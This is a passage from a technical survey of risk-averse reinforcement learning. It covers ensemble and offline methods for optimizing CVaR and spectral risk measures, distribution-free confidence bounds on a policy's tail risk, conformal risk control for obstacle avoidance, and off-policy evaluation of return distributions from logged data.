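Rigter and colleagues show how the two kinds of uncertainty combine in a simple case. Suppose each member predicts a normal distribution for the next state with standard deviation σ_A, the members' means vary with standard deviation σ_E, and value changes linearly with slope K. CVaR then subtracts an amount proportional to

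|K| √(σ_A² + σ_E²).

At level 0.1, the multiplier is about 1.75. With K = 1, σ_A = 3 and σ_E = 4, the penalty is 8.8. An action whose outcomes have a standard deviation of 5 from chance alone gets the same penalty. If K = 0, the value does not depend on the next state, so the agent can ignore the members' disagreement about it.

The method pools the ensemble afresh at each step, like the averaged model in the betting example. The nested objective partly compensates for this. In the betting example, nested CVaR at 0.75 scores each bet at −0.67, so three bets score −2, which is also the static score when one unknown model determines all three. But the nested objective still gives no value to betting once to learn which model is right. Rigter and colleagues argue that nested risk suits fixed datasets because it discourages uncertain actions at every step, while static risk would require their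 method to reweight whole runs.

The evaluation used static CVaR at 0.1 and five random seeds. On a currency-exchange task, 1R2R scored 64.0, compared with 31.4 without risk aversion and 61.3 with a single model instead of an ensemble. Risk aversion clearly helped, and the ensemble added little. On simulated HIV treatment, where the agent chooses drug doses, 1R2R scored 53.9 and the single-model version scored 47.3, but the single-model version's standard deviation was 12.4. In robot tasks without added noise, removing either risk aversion or the ensemble often made training unstable. 1R2R did poorly on noisy robot data that mixed expert and mediocre behaviour. On one such dataset it scored 10.8, while a simpler method that imitates the data scored 60.2.

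Rigter and colleagues chose the risk parameter and the length of simulated runs for these tests by trying policies in the true environment, so the tests were not fully offline. A designer with only a dataset can't tune these settings that way.

All members of an ensemble can also make the same error. If a disaster is missing from 100 tries, every member trained on those tries may omit it, and the pooled prediction then omits it too. A Bayesian model can retain the possibility. With a uniform prior over the disaster's probability, 100 safe tries leave a probability of 1/102 that the next try ends in disaster. If the disaster gives a reward of −50 and the action otherwise gives 1, the pooled CVaR at 0.05 is about −9.0, so the agent declines the action in favour of a certain reward of 0.4. This protection comes from the prior, and training several networks from different random starting points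 doesn't supply one for events absent from the data.

### Staying close to the data

In their actor-critic paper, Moghimi and Ku instead handle fixed datasets by optimizing static spectral measures without a model and keeping the learned policy close to the one that collected the data. One version, OAC-SRM, gives more weight to recorded actions that look better under the current utility function h. The other, TD3BC-SRM, penalizes the distance between the policy's actions and the recorded ones.

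On the HIV dataset that Rigter and colleagues used, TD3BC-SRM scored 43.7 on CVaR at 0.1 and 76.0 on the mean, while its risk-neutral counterpart scored 37.3 and 71.8. Earlier, 1R2R scored 53.9 and 73.5, which suggests that the ensemble does better in the tail. This comparison is rough because the two papers may scale scores differently and Moghimi and Ku didn't run 1R2R. They criticize model-based methods for needing a lot of computation and for accumulating errors over simulated steps.

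The robot results were mixed. In a walking task, the spectral objective raised CVaR at 0.2 from 69.8 to 81.9, though the risk-neutral result varied by 20 points between seeds. In a hopping task, it lowered CVaR from 56.6 to 43.4. Moghimi and Ku suggest that noisy estimates of the lower quantiles may be responsible.

Their portfolio task shows what staying close to the data can cost. The agent divides money between American shares, gold and cash, using prices from 2005 to 2024, with the last fifth reserved for testing. The dataset came from an agent that maximized returns. In the version published in 2026, Moghimi and Ku added a comparison with simply holding equal shares of all three:

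| Policy in the test period | Mean | CVaR at 0.2 | Largest fall in value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 100.0 | 0.8 ± 2.2 | 24.3% |
| 0.2 mean, 0.8 CVaR | 84.5 | 30.7 ± 15.9 | 15.3% |
| CVaR alone | 87.4 | 33.2 ± 40.6 | 24.5% |
| Equal shares | 89.0 | 40.8 | 3.6% |

Equal shares did better than both risk-averse policies on every measure in the table. Moghimi and Ku explain that the dataset contained no such diversified portfolios, so a policy that stays close to the data can't learn them. A model could avoid this limitation because the agent's choices don't affect prices in this task. A planner with the price history can therefore work out what any portfolio would have returned, including ones the original agent never tried.

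### Disagreement as a warning of danger

A simpler use of an ensemble is to subtract a penalty wherever its members disagree. Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, tested this on a simulated robot that has to reach a goal among eight fixed and four moving obstacles. The robot observes its surroundings through 32 beams that measure distance. At each step, the planner simulates 50 action sequences of ten steps and minimizes the final distance to the goal plus a weighted risk penalty. Wang compared disagreement within a three-member ensemble with three other signals over 200 runs per setting, using the same starting positions and obstacles for each signal:

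| Penalty weight | Disagreement | Learned collision predictor | Predicted time to collision | Smallest distance to an obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 1 | 30% | 16% | 12% | 4% |
| 5 | 34% | 14% | 11% | 1% |

Penalizing disagreement did not reduce the collision rate and may have increased it. The rate rose from 26 to 34 percent, an increase with a standard error of about 4.6 points if one ignores the matching of runs, so the harm is less certain than the lack of benefit.

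Disagreement correlated only weakly (0.11) with closeness to obstacles. The correlation was 0.21 near fixed obstacles and −0.06 near moving ones. A moving obstacle's path is easy to predict once the robot has observed the obstacle, so the members agree about it even when a collision is close. In open space they can disagree about harmless details. Wang limits the conclusion to partly observed environments in which costs change sharply, and reports that disagreement penalties work better in smooth, fully observed tasks.

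Defenders of ensembles can reasonably reply that the planner's objective contains no cost for collisions apart from the risk penalty, so disagreement has to stand in for harm. A risk measure applied to the ensemble's predicted returns accounts for harm directly. If all three members predict a crash with a return of −5, their disagreement is zero but the pooled CVaR is −5. If they predict different positions that all lead to a return of 5, the disagreement is large but the CVaR is 5. The factor K in the formula for 1R2R makes the same distinction.

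The comparison also favours the other signals, because the distance signal uses the measured positions of obstacles and the collision predictor learned from about 50,000 labelled steps. The disagreement signal had neither kind of information. Three ensemble members are few for estimating a spread, and Wang substituted random variation within a single network when there was no ensemble.

Wang tested the disagreement penalty but not pooling predicted returns, and this reply supports only pooling. Pooling would still fail if every model in the ensemble failed to predict the same obstacle.

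## Testing a policy's risk in the true environment

Running the policy in the true environment is the only way to detect an error that all the candidate models share. Scoring those runs is simple, but a cautious spectrum puts most of its weight on outcomes that few runs produce.

### Estimating the score from test runs

The tester runs the policy n times from the starting state and sorts the returns. The i-th lowest return gets a weight equal to the area under φ between (i − 1)/n and i/n, and the weighted sum estimates the policy's risk. The runs must be independent, and a reward-tracking policy must start each run with its original target.

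With 100 runs, the dual-power spectrum with ν = 2 gives the lowest return a weight of 0.0199 and the highest 0.0001, so every run affects the risk estimate. CVaR at 0.05 uses only the lowest five returns, with a weight of 0.2 each.

The earlier action pays +1 in 99 percent of cases and −50 otherwise, so its CVaR at 0.05 is −9.2. With 100 runs per test, the estimated CVaR is 1 if no loss occurs (37 percent of tests), −9.2 if one occurs (37 percent) and −19.4 if two occur (18 percent). The standard error of this estimate is about 10, compared with 0.5 for the mean. Estimating the CVaR as precisely as the mean takes about 400 times as many runs.

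If only one kind of failure matters, the tester can count failures. An event of probability 1 percent has a 95 percent chance of appearing at least once in 299 runs, so 299 runs without a failure show, at 95 percent confidence, that the failure probability is below 1 percent. A test that allows one failure needs 473 runs for the same conclusion. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023) derive this kind of bound for robots in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*. They also note that a tester who picks the best of several policies from the same runs has to correct for the choice, for instance by dividing the permitted error probability by the number of policies.

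### A distribution-free confidence bound

The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality bounds the error of the whole sample distribution without assuming anything about its shape. With probability at least 1 − δ, the sample's cumulative distribution function is nowhere further from the true one than

Δ = √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

For 1,000 runs and 95 percent confidence, Δ is 0.043. To find the lowest CVaR consistent with the data, the tester moves a fraction Δ of the probability from the best returns to the worst possible return. To find the highest CVaR at level α, the tester discards the lowest fraction Δ of the sample and averages the next fraction α.

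Suppose the observed returns spread evenly from 6 to 10, and the tester knows only that returns lie between 0 and 10. The intervals are then:

| Runs | Mean (estimate 8) | CVaR at 0.5 (estimate 7) | CVaR at 0.05 (estimate 6.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.57 to 8.17 | 6.32 to 7.17 | 0.85 to 6.27 |
| 10,000 | 7.86 to 8.05 | 6.78 to 7.05 | 4.42 to 6.15 |
| 100,000 | 7.96 to 8.02 | 6.93 to 7.02 | 5.57 to 6.12 |

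After 1,000 runs, CVaR at 0.05 is almost undetermined, although no run returned less than 6, because the tail contains 5 percent of the probability and the inequality allows 4.3 percent to be at a return of zero. In general, the worst possible return receives the weight that φ puts on the lowest fraction Δ of outcomes. At 1,000 runs, this weight is 86 percent for CVaR at 0.05, 19 percent for the exponential spectrum with λ = 5 and 8 percent for the dual-power spectrum with ν = 2. It is 21 percent for the proportional hazard spectrum with c = 0.5, so the method still works even though φ(0) is infinite for that spectrum.

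Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means*, built these bounds into a tool for simulating probabilistic models. They stress that one band covers quantiles, CVaR and exponential utility together, so a tester can report several risk levels without widening the intervals. The number of states doesn't affect the bounds. On a model with 17 billion states, their interval for CVaR at 0.3 shrank from 4.56–10.14 with 100 runs to 7.28–9.21 with 1,000.

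### Sharper bounds

A tester who only needs a lower bound on CVaR can do better. In 2019 Philip Thomas and Erik Learned-Miller used the one-sided version of the inequality, with ln(1/δ) in place of ln(2/δ), which reduces Δ to 0.039 at 1,000 runs. An older bound, published by Brown in 2007 for continuous distributions, allows the true CVaR to fall below the estimate by at most

(range of returns) × √(5 ln(3/δ)/(αn)).

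Brown's error grows only as 1/√α when α shrinks, whereas the DKW error grows as 1/α. For a lower bound on returns, neither Brown's bound nor the 2019 bound is tighter in every case, as Thomas (2020) notes in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata*, although *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) describes the 2019 bounds as tighter. Thomas also corrects the original paper's claim about which limit on the values matters. For returns, the lower bound depends on the worst possible return, not the best.

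The utility reading of CVaR gives another bound, which is often much sharper. For any target b, CVaR is at least b minus 1/α times the expected shortfall below b. If the tester fixes b before the test, only an ordinary mean remains to be bounded, and most runs have a shortfall of zero. An inequality by Maurer and Pontil takes advantage of this low variance. Bourigault and Bourigault (2026), in *Coverage Cliffs in Off-Policy Quantile Certification*, apply it to logged decisions. Here it says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected shortfall is at most

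(sample mean) + √(2v ln(2/δ)/n) + 7M ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)),

where v is the sample variance of the shortfalls and M is the largest possible shortfall. In the example, with b = 6.2, the three methods give these lower bounds on CVaR at 0.05:

| Method | 1,000 runs | 10,000 runs | 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown | none above 0 | 4.08 | 5.46 |
| Thomas and Learned-Miller | 1.36 | 4.59 | 5.62 |
| Target fixed at 6.2 | 4.99 | 5.98 | 6.08 |

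The planner's starting target is a natural choice for b. A poor choice loosens the bound but leaves it valid. With b = 7, for instance, the bound could never rise above 4.5. For other bounded spectra, the planner's final utility function h can replace the target, because any fixed h gives a lower bound on the score.

All three methods require a known lower bound on the return. Bounded rewards and discounting always give one, though it may be far below any return the policy produces. Without a bound, the tester has to make an assumption about the tail of the return distribution, as *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* (2020) does.

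Runs in a simulator take fewer resources than runs in the true environment, but they add the simulator's error. *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) bounds the CVaR of one variable using samples of another variable with a similar distribution. If the simulated and true distribution functions differ by up to 0.01, a fifth of the worst 5% of true returns could equal the worst possible return, even with unlimited simulated runs.

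Sometimes the tester can sample parts of a process separately, such as single calls in a chain of language-model calls. Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*, use a pilot model to estimate how much each part affects CVaR, then allocate more of the sampling budget to the parts with the largest effect. On financial questions reviewed in six calls, the squared error was 2.4 to 3.4 times lower than when sampling complete runs.

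### Conformal risk control

In June 2026, Eom and Ersal proposed using recorded prediction errors to correct the planner itself. Their simulated vehicle predicts where an obstacle will be and keeps an extra distance λ from it. The loss is the distance between the obstacle's predicted and actual positions, minus λ. Larger losses are worse, so they get more weight.

The method picks the smallest λ for which

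(Σ wᵢLᵢ + w_max B) / (Σ wᵢ + w_max) ≤ θ.

Here Lᵢ is the loss on the i-th recorded prediction, wᵢ is the spectrum's weight at that loss's rank, and θ is the permitted risk. The terms with w_max, the largest weight, and B, the largest possible loss, account for the next, unseen case by assigning it both values. For CVaR over the worst tenth of cases, with B = 5 metres and θ = 0, these terms add about 0.05 metres to λ with 1,000 recorded predictions and about 0.45 metres with 100.

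The method assumes that recorded and future cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, and that losses are bounded and never increase with λ. It makes no assumption about the shape of the errors. The weights also depend on the distribution of losses, which the proof assumes is known. The experiments estimated it from 100 separate cases, and using 1,000 brought no meaningful improvement.

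In 1,000 simulations with a moving obstacle, the predictions were off by half a metre in each direction. A planner that sampled from the faulty predictor violated its risk constraint in 52.9 percent of runs and avoided the obstacle in 67.5 percent. With conformal correction, the constraint was violated in 6.0 percent of runs and the obstacle was avoided in all of them. The comparison favours the conformal method because the other planner had no access to the recorded errors and could not correct for the bias.

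The guarantee is an average over all obstacle paths, so the risk on a particular path can exceed the limit, which explains the remaining 6 percent. The guarantee covers errors in predicted positions, not the policy's return. If a new policy takes the vehicle into situations unlike the recorded ones, exchangeability fails.

### Evaluating a policy from logged data

When a new policy is too dangerous or expensive to run, the tester may have a log of runs under an older one. Importance weighting corrects for the difference between the two policies. If the old policy chose an action with probability 0.1 and the new one always chooses it, each logged use of that action gets a weight of 1/0.1 = 10. The weight of a run is the product of these ratios over its steps.

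Applying such weights to the returns themselves corrects only the mean. Chandak, Niekum and colleagues (2021) instead estimate the whole distribution of returns in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*. To estimate the probability that a return is at most z, they add up the weights of the logged runs whose returns are at most z and divide by n. CVaR or any other spectral score can then be computed from this distribution. The log must record the old policy's action probabilities, and the old policy must have had a reasonable chance of taking every action that the new one takes.

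The variance can grow exponentially with the length of a run. Suppose the old policy chose between two actions at random and the new one is deterministic. A run of ten steps matches the new policy with probability 1/1,024, and all other runs get weight zero. A log of 100,000 runs then contains about 98 usable runs, so CVaR at 0.05 is again estimated from about five. With 20 steps, about one run in a million matches.

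The DKW inequality does not apply directly, because the weights are unequal and need not add up to n. Chandak and colleagues therefore compute separate confidence intervals for the cumulative distribution function at a few chosen returns, then bound it at all other returns using the fact that it never decreases.

In the lower tail, adding up the weights of the bad runs is better than adding up the weights of the good runs and subtracting the result from 1, because the second method includes the random variation in nearly all the weights. *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes* (Huang, Leqi and colleagues, 2022) derives the variance of both. One remark in the paper recommends subtraction for cautious measures of reward, but the paper's formulas imply the opposite.

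Bourigault and Bourigault measured how much this choice matters when a router picks one of five language models for each request. To have a 90 percent chance of certifying that at most 5 percent of requests exceed a cost budget, the tester needed about 1,900 logged requests when counting expensive requests and 26,700 when counting cheap ones. For a limit of 1 percent, the first method needed 8,600, and the second failed even with 300,000. These certificates cover single decisions and limit only how often costs exceed the budget, not by how much. In a separate simulation, choosing and certifying the policy on the same log without a correction gave a false certificate rate of about 10 percent instead of the intended 5.

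A good learned model can reduce the variance of the estimate. The doubly robust estimator of Huang and colleagues starts with the model's predicted return distribution and corrects it with the weighted logged data. It is unbiased even if the model is wrong. In their 2022 tests, with runs of 200 steps, it did better than weighting alone in both a cliff-walking task and simulated diabetes treatment. With very little data, the model alone could do better still. In the cliff task, however, the model predicted the worst outcomes poorly, although it predicted the best ones well.

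*Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026) uses neural networks to learn the quantile function of the return from logged data. According to its theory, this method can estimate the whole return distribution with the same sample size that conventional methods need to estimate the mean alone.

### When the log never visits the risky states

No weighting can recover outcomes that the old policy could not produce. Suppose 2 percent of the new policy's runs would enter states that the old policy never reaches, and the returns of the other runs are again spread evenly from 6 to 10. If those 2 percent all return 0, CVaR at 0.05 is 3.64, and if they all return 10, it is 6.10. More data from the old policy cannot narrow this range. If such runs make up 5 percent or more of the total, the log gives no useful lower bound.

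Testers can detect the problem from the average weight, which will be close to 0.98 in a large log instead of 1. They often rescale the weights to average 1 to reduce the variance, but this hides the gap.

*Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) analyses a similar problem for predictors whose past use determined which outcomes were recorded. In one example, the records cover a quarter of the cases, half with outcome 0 and half with outcome 1. A predictor that always says 0 and one that always says 1 are each wrong in half of the recorded cases. But if every unrecorded outcome is 0, the average error over the worst half of all cases is 0.25 for the first predictor and 1 for the second. These values are swapped if every unrecorded outcome is 1.

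Mansouri narrows the range by assuming a limit on how far the odds in hidden cases can differ from those in similar recorded cases. If 1 percent of the recorded cases end badly and the odds can at most double, then at most about 2 percent of the hidden cases do. The limit has to come from outside knowledge. The method also needs some recorded cases of every kind, so it does not help with states that are absent from the log.

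The alternative is to collect the missing outcomes, starting with those that affect the tail most. In Mansouri's tests on loan data, recovering about 16 percent of the hidden outcomes in this order reduced the estimated ambiguity by a median of 61 percent, compared with 16 percent for a random selection. For a policy, the equivalent is a small number of supervised runs that start in the unvisited states.

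### Finding the cause of a bad result

A disappointing score can come from the model, the solver or the objective. The following procedure helps to separate them:

1. Simulate the planned policy in the learned model, and compare its score with the value that the solver reported.
2. Run the policy in the true environment, and compare the observed return quantiles with the simulated ones.
3. Repeat both steps for policies planned at several other risk levels, including the risk-neutral policy.
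4. Score every policy by the chosen risk measure, in the model and in the true environment.

The first step needs no runs in the true environment. In the counterexample to planning by risk level, the solver returns a value of 4 for a policy that scores −14 in the same process. The model is correct there, so the error must come from the solver. The solver has also failed if the risk-neutral policy scores better than the cautious one in the model under the cautious risk measure, because a better policy was available.

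Comparing means in the second step is not enough, as the coin game with a bonus of 0.05 showed. Comparing quantiles does reveal that model's error, because it predicts 0.1 for all of them, while the observed 5 percent quantile is −1.7 and the 95 percent quantile is 1.9. How the gap between predicted and observed values varies across risk levels helps to identify the error. A gap of the same size at every level suggests that the model's rewards are off by a constant amount. If the means agree but the gap widens as the level falls, the model has too little spread.

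A gap that appears only at the lowest levels suggests that the model omits a rare event. The DKW band is too wide to detect this reliably, because a disaster of probability 0.01 fits inside a band of 0.043. The tester should also look for returns below the lowest one possible under the model, since a single such return shows that the model is wrong.

Testing the risk-neutral policy can reveal model errors that testing the cautious policy misses. If the model adds random losses to an action that is actually safe, the cautious policy never takes that action, so its returns match the prediction. The risk-neutral policy does take it, and its returns are steadier than predicted. A tester comparing two policies in the real environment cannot validly keep adding runs until an ordinary fixed-sample bound gives a clear answer. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) provides a sequential test for robot policies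 that allows stopping as soon as the evidence is sufficient.

| Pattern | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The solver's value differs from the policy's simulated score under the same measure | Solver |
| Another tested policy scores higher in the model | Solver |
| Observed quantiles differ from the predicted ones by more than chance allows | Model |
| Predictions hold and no tested policy scores higher, but the outcomes are unacceptable | Objective |

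A nested planner needs separate treatment because its reported value is not a static score. If its policy is the best under the nested measure but another policy is better under the static one, the solver has worked correctly and the designer has to decide which objective to use. An unacceptable result can also mean that the spectrum ignores outcomes the designer cares about, as CVaR ignores good returns.

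The model may underrate a policy that nobody has run, even when every tested prediction holds. In the six-branch example, leaving at the start gives exactly the predicted return, so testing only that policy doesn't show that staying would have been better. The test should therefore include the policies that the model ranks just below the top-ranked one.
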